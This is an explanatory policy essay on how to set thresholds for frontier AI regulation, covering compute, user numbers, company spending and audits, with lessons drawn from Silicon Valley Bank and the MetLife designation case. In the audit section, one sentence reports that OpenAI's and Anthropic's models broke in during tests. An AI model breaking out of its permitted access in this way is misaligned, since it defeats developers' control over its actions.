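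A threshold based on user numbers does not suit duties to prevent rare disasters, because these duties need to apply before a model is released. A developer needs to protect a dangerous model against theft as soon as the model exists, and to test it for dangerous abilities before using it internally. Regulators would have to trigger these duties by training compute, a capability test or an individual decision.

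There is reason for caution about using reach to place a model in the AI Act's class with systemic risk, because some of the extra duties would do little about harms such as bias. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice that providers can follow to meet those duties. The draft's four main risks all came from advanced capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democracy were secondary. They conclude that most of the duties are general enough to cover bias, since a provider could include bias tests in its risk reports. But the provider of a popular, unremarkable model would also have to protect its parameters against theft, which would do nothing about bias. The DSA's duties fit such a provider better, provided its chatbot falls within one of the DSA's categories, but a chatbot that never searches the web might not, even with 60 million users.

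## Designating the company by its spending, revenue or assets

Training compute and user numbers describe a model or a service built on one. Legislators can also designate a company by its spending, revenue or assets, and then regulate its work on AI as a whole. The American state laws do this in part, since they reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests designating developers by their yearly spending on AI research and development, without any test of their models.

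### Risks that no single model contains

They argue that training compute is a flawed proxy and that a law about models misses dangers that arise elsewhere in a company. For example, a foreign government might steal an important algorithmic secret that a developer guarded badly and use it to train its own models, or an employee hired without proper vetting might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Testing the developer's models would not reveal either problem.

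Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's strongest model can act skilfully on its own but lacks secret data about biological weapons, which a much weaker model has. The stronger model might be the only one to cross a compute threshold, and evaluating it alone could miss the danger.

A law that regulates models must also define when a developer has made a new one, which is difficult because developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and add software around them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a designated company to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running, and to disclose major decisions between reports. The company could then decide for itself what counts as a separate model.

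They also would not base designation directly on dangerous abilities. If the duties began only when tests revealed such an ability, a developer could avoid the duties by not testing. A company designated for its spending has no such reason to avoid testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take American financial regulation as their precedent because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Many banking rules apply to the bank itself and depend on its size, because a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through mismanagement. Regulators instead approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

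These arguments support company-wide duties more strongly than they support a spending trigger. Legislators could designate any company that has trained a model with 10^26 operations, then regulate its security, staff vetting and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

### A trigger of one billion dollars

Their sample statutory wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Research counts if its express or foreseeable aim is a model that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical human. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on computing power or combine several conditions. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 uses the same figure as an alternative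 to its revenue test.

Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company is building. A laboratory may develop advanced models for years before it sells anything, and a revenue threshold would miss it until then. Because planned spending counts too, the duties can begin before the research is finished.

The threshold of 1 billion dollars a year is high. A developer that spent nothing on staff or experiments could pay for eight training runs of 10^26 operations in a year, at about 112 million dollars each, and stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

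A regulator setting a compute threshold has to settle questions such as whether to count the same computation twice when a training run fails and restarts, or how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A spending threshold avoids some of these questions, since failed runs cost money like any others, but it creates accounting problems. Suppose two companies each use 600 million chip-hours for identical research. One rents its chips at 2 dollars an hour and spends 1.2 billion dollars. The other owns its chips, which cost it 1 dollar an hour, and spends 600 million dollars. A threshold set between those two amounts would cover only the first company.

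A statute could fix that by valuing all computing time at market prices, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Disputes about a company's "foreseeable aim" and about how much of an engineer's salary belongs to covered research would be harder to settle.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. This is probably right as far as false positives go, because cheaper chips do not make it much easier for a start-up to raise 1 billion dollars.

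False negatives are likely to increase, however, because more efficient training and cheaper chips let companies train more capable models for the same money. If training efficiency triples each year, a training programme that cost 1 billion dollars would cost about 110 million two years later, even at constant chip prices. Salaries and experiments will not become cheaper at that rate, so the actual fall would be smaller. But a company just below a fixed spending threshold could still build more capable models each year.

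### Split companies, small developers and harmless giants

A developer might try to avoid designation by dividing its research among several companies, each spending 400 million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already deals with this tactic in other areas. Courts can disregard the separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat related businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls whom. They add that a sham division would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

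That answers the objection only for sham divisions. If an independent supplier spends $700 million on a base model and another company spends $700 million improving it, neither crosses the threshold, although together they have spent $1.4 billion.

A small developer with a dangerous model is a bigger problem for the proposal. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread to many companies well behind the frontier, which would make regulating the largest developers inadequate. They still consider such regulation necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. For smaller developers, they suggest a separate framework if few enough of them are dangerous. They also suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Restricting who may possess or use powerful models is another possibility, but it would threaten personal liberty. They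 admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate AI behind the frontier.

A threshold based on company size can also cover large firms whose AI work is harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that customary measures of size may cover huge companies in other industries that are merely exploring AI. Total revenue has this problem because it includes an oil company's petrol sales as well as its income from AI. California avoids the problem by also requiring a training run above 10^26 operations. The spending trigger avoids it by counting only research on general-purpose AI, so a bank could spend 2 billion dollars on fraud detection without being covered. But a company that spent the same amount on a poor chatbot would be covered, and the sample wording gives it no right of rebuttal.

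### The California report's four kinds of threshold

Governor Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It advises starting from the purpose of the rule. A state that wants to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few employees, and one that fears misuse could base its threshold on what the models can do. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold and match each to a familiar American or European rule.

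| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Similar rule elsewhere | When the figure is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with up to 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records | Before training |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Before training, as an estimate |
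| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Parts of children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After development |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The Digital Services Act's 45 million users | After release |

The last column matters because an authority cannot expect a company to follow rules about its training data if nobody knows until after release that the rules apply. It also matters in practice whether people agree on how to measure the quantity and whether outsiders can check it. On outside checking, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and hardly any reported that it did.

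They advise against generic thresholds based on the developer. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, has built a very influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by number of employees. This criticism applies less to spending on AI research, which is a more specific measure than headcount, but an efficient developer could still stay below a spending threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using training compute alone. Besides the problems that efficiency gains, distillation and inference pose for this measure, they note that models for text, images and sound use vastly different amounts of compute, so a single threshold cannot suit them all. Training compute also does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute only as a first filter, if at all.

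They find thresholds based on risk tests or actual impact promising, because these come closest to what safety laws are about. But experts disagree about which tests to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it. Since no measure meets every criterion, they want legislators to allow both the metric and the number to be changed. A law that only lets an agency raise a threshold from 1 billion dollars to 2 billion would fall short of this, because the metric would stay fixed.

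### What should trigger an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security, its decisions about safety and the systems it uses only internally. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests later that year support this approach, because the danger arose inside the companies.

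For the trigger, however, they measure capability directly. They call a general-purpose system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. But the number of systems covered then depends on the pace of progress. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be almost as high as this year's, and very few systems would score between the two.

They acknowledge that compute, revenue and spending are more common in regulation because authorities can administer them more easily and companies can predict the result. They give pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong. A spending trigger would have worked better after the shift to reinforcement learning, since it counts research spending whatever the method.

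Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce errors. Legislators could set several thresholds and require only one to be met, so that a specialised biological model qualifies even if it does badly on general tests. Officials with technical knowledge could also quickly exempt companies that do not need an audit, which would work like a right of rebuttal. Brundage and colleagues add that a low threshold, which covers more companies, creates demand for auditors but may encourage them to produce cheap, careless audits.

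The paper's dozens of co-authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani, so its support for looking at the whole company is not independent of the two earlier works. However, not every co-author endorses every claim in the paper.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the line that moved

Nobody has yet tested a spending threshold on AI developers, but American banks have been subject to asset thresholds for more than a decade. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act put stricter rules on banking groups with at least 50 billion dollars in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to 250 billion, but the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could still apply the rules to groups with between 100 and 250 billion. Congress thus presumed that banks in that range did not need the stricter rules, and the Federal Reserve had to rebut that presumption to apply them.

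Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, grew from 71 billion dollars in assets to over 211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its review of the bank's failure. The bank itself had about 209 billion at the end of 2022. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced it was selling securities and raising capital. Depositors withdrew over 40 billion dollars the next day, and California closed the bank on 10 March.

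The Federal Reserve compared the rules that applied to the group with those the group would have faced without the 2018 law and the regulations that followed.

| Requirement | March 2023 | Without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets to cover 30 days of outflows under stress | No standard ratio | At least 100 percent |
| Stress test by the Federal Reserve | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 |
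| Stress tests by the company | Not required | Twice a year |
| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Could leave them out of its capital | Had to count them |

The group would have failed the liquidity requirement. Its ratio was about 91 percent in December 2022, a shortfall of 8 billion dollars, and about 83 percent in February 2023, a shortfall of 14 billion. Counting the unrealised losses would have reduced its capital by 1.9 billion dollars.

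It is less clear that the stricter rules would have saved the bank. A shortfall of 14 billion dollars at a ratio of 83 percent implies that the rule assumed outflows of roughly 80 billion over 30 days. Depositors withdrew or were expected to withdraw about 140 billion in two days. Even a bank that met the requirement would have run out of liquid assets, unless the rule had prevented the run by making it manage its money more carefully. The Federal Reserve concluded that the stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

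In its cover letter to the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) also gave other causes, calling the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and admitting that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The asset thresholds contributed to this weak supervision. While the bank was small, supervisors reviewed its liquidity only to the limited extent meant for smaller firms, and rated that liquidity as strong. After the bank crossed 100 billion dollars in assets, long transition periods delayed its new duties, and supervisors did not want to appear to be applying large-bank standards early. The bank's earlier good ratings also made a downgrade harder.

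Critics doubt that the change in the law deserves so much blame. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts that managers and supervisors failed, but names inflation and the central bank's own tightening as the third main cause. Rising rates explain the timing, though they affected other banks too. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog calls the review's most interesting conclusions its "most nebulous", including the claim that a change in supervisory attitudes did harm. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) stresses the bank's concentrated customer base, uninsured deposits and poor controls during rapid growth, none of which is measured by a bank's total assets.

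Congress also allowed stricter rules for a bank of this size. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains that the Federal Reserve removed the standard liquidity ratio for most banks in this group in 2019. The Federal Reserve could designate banks on qualitative grounds but chose to do so sparingly. If an AI law lets officials designate developers below a threshold, they too might rarely use that power.

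The old 50 billion dollar threshold would not by itself have imposed the full liquidity ratio. That requirement applied to banking groups with at least 250 billion dollars in assets or at least 10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank's group had passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, although it earned substantially all its revenue from American clients. The old rules would therefore have applied the full ratio to a dangerous bank partly by accident, which is an argument for having more than one threshold, each sufficient on its own. The Federal Reserve adds that the group might have kept its assets and foreign exposure down if the old thresholds had remained.

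### Banks that stay just below a line

There is evidence that banks limit their size to avoid stricter rules. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimates what the Dodd-Frank Act cost American banks from the distribution of their sizes around regulatory thresholds. Some banks stop growing just below the size at which stricter rules begin, and the resulting distortion in the distribution shows how much they will give up to avoid those rules.

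As a simplified example, suppose banks earn a yearly profit of 1 percent on their assets, and the duties that apply above 50 billion dollars cost each bank 30 million dollars a year. A bank that would otherwise grow to 52 billion gives up 20 million in yearly profit by stopping at 50 billion, which is less than the duties would cost, so it stops. A bank that would grow beyond 53 billion would give up more than 30 million, so it crosses the threshold. A researcher who sees hardly any banks between 50 and 53 billion can therefore infer that the duties cost about 30 million a year.

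Alvero and colleagues found that the costs were substantial but much lower than the banks' own estimates. This suggests caution about AI companies' complaints too, but regulators would need enough developers near a threshold to repeat the study, and the five to ten companies at the frontier are too few to provide a distribution.

The same arithmetic suggests that only developers close to a spending line would try to avoid it. If the line is 1 billion dollars and the duties cost 20 million a year, a company planning to spend 1.01 billion on research might cut 10 million. One planning to spend 3 billion would have to cut two thirds of its research, so it would probably accept the duties. But developers can also move spending from December to January or reclassify it, which costs less than cutting it, so avoidance may be harder to see than it is among banks.

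### MetLife and designation without a number

For non-bank financial companies, such as insurers, the Dodd-Frank Act instead lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior regulators, designate a company after assessing it individually. The council designated three insurers, AIG, Prudential and MetLife. Only MetLife challenged its designation in court, according to Business Insurance (2016).

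MetLife won its case in March 2016. Judge Rosemary Collyer found the company eligible for designation but called the process "fatally flawed", according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), found that the council had ignored or abandoned, without explanation, two definitions in its own guidance on how it would interpret the law. The council had examined what would happen if MetLife got into serious difficulty, but not how likely that was. The judge also faulted it for not considering the costs of designation, a requirement that Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) traces to a then-recent Supreme Court decision. The government appealed but later dropped the case.

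A bank above an asset threshold could hardly have won on these grounds. Congress had already decided that its size was enough, so nobody needed to estimate its chance of failure or the cost of regulating it. The council could consider facts that an asset figure leaves out, but the company could challenge each step of its assessment.

An agency that designated AI developers individually under American law would face similar demands. It would be legally safer if it published criteria it could follow and recorded why the duties were worth their cost in each case. Showing that the duties are worth their cost is hard when the risk is new. If the agency had to show how likely a developer was to cause a disaster, it might never designate anyone.

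### How far the banking comparison goes

The comparison between banks and AI developers is strongest on how the companies are run. Both change their products quickly, and weak internal controls can undermine all of a company's products at once. Both can also outgrow the categories their regulators put them in. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in about two years, and the duties that came with its larger size took effect too late. A law that designates AI developers by their spending could fail in the same way if it had long transition periods, so it matters that Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger includes planned spending.

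Bank regulation is a weaker guide to what a company's size measures. A bank's assets indicate roughly how much others could lose if it failed, although Silicon Valley Bank's failure alarmed depositors at other banks even though it was below the main asset threshold. What an AI developer owns or spends does not limit the harm from its model in this way. A company with a budget of 50 million dollars might build a specialised model that helps someone start an epidemic. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a failed bank's creditors recover part of their money.

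Banks also report their assets under established accounting rules, but no such standard defines spending on general-purpose AI. Regulators would have to write one before they could tell which companies were near the threshold.

Some proposals would copy the financial model more closely. According to Lawfare, the American executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that would make binding rules for all frontier developers under a government agency's supervision. Legislators would still need a threshold to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

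The most important difference is in the oversight of companies below the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank escaped some of the stricter rules, but it still had capital requirements, regular examinations and a supervisor that knew about many of its weaknesses. An AI developer below a spending threshold might have no specialised supervisor. Legislators who choose a high threshold could reduce this gap by asking smaller developers to report briefly each year on their largest training run and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities. That would cost far less than a full safety programme and give regulators some basis for designating a small company with a dangerous model.
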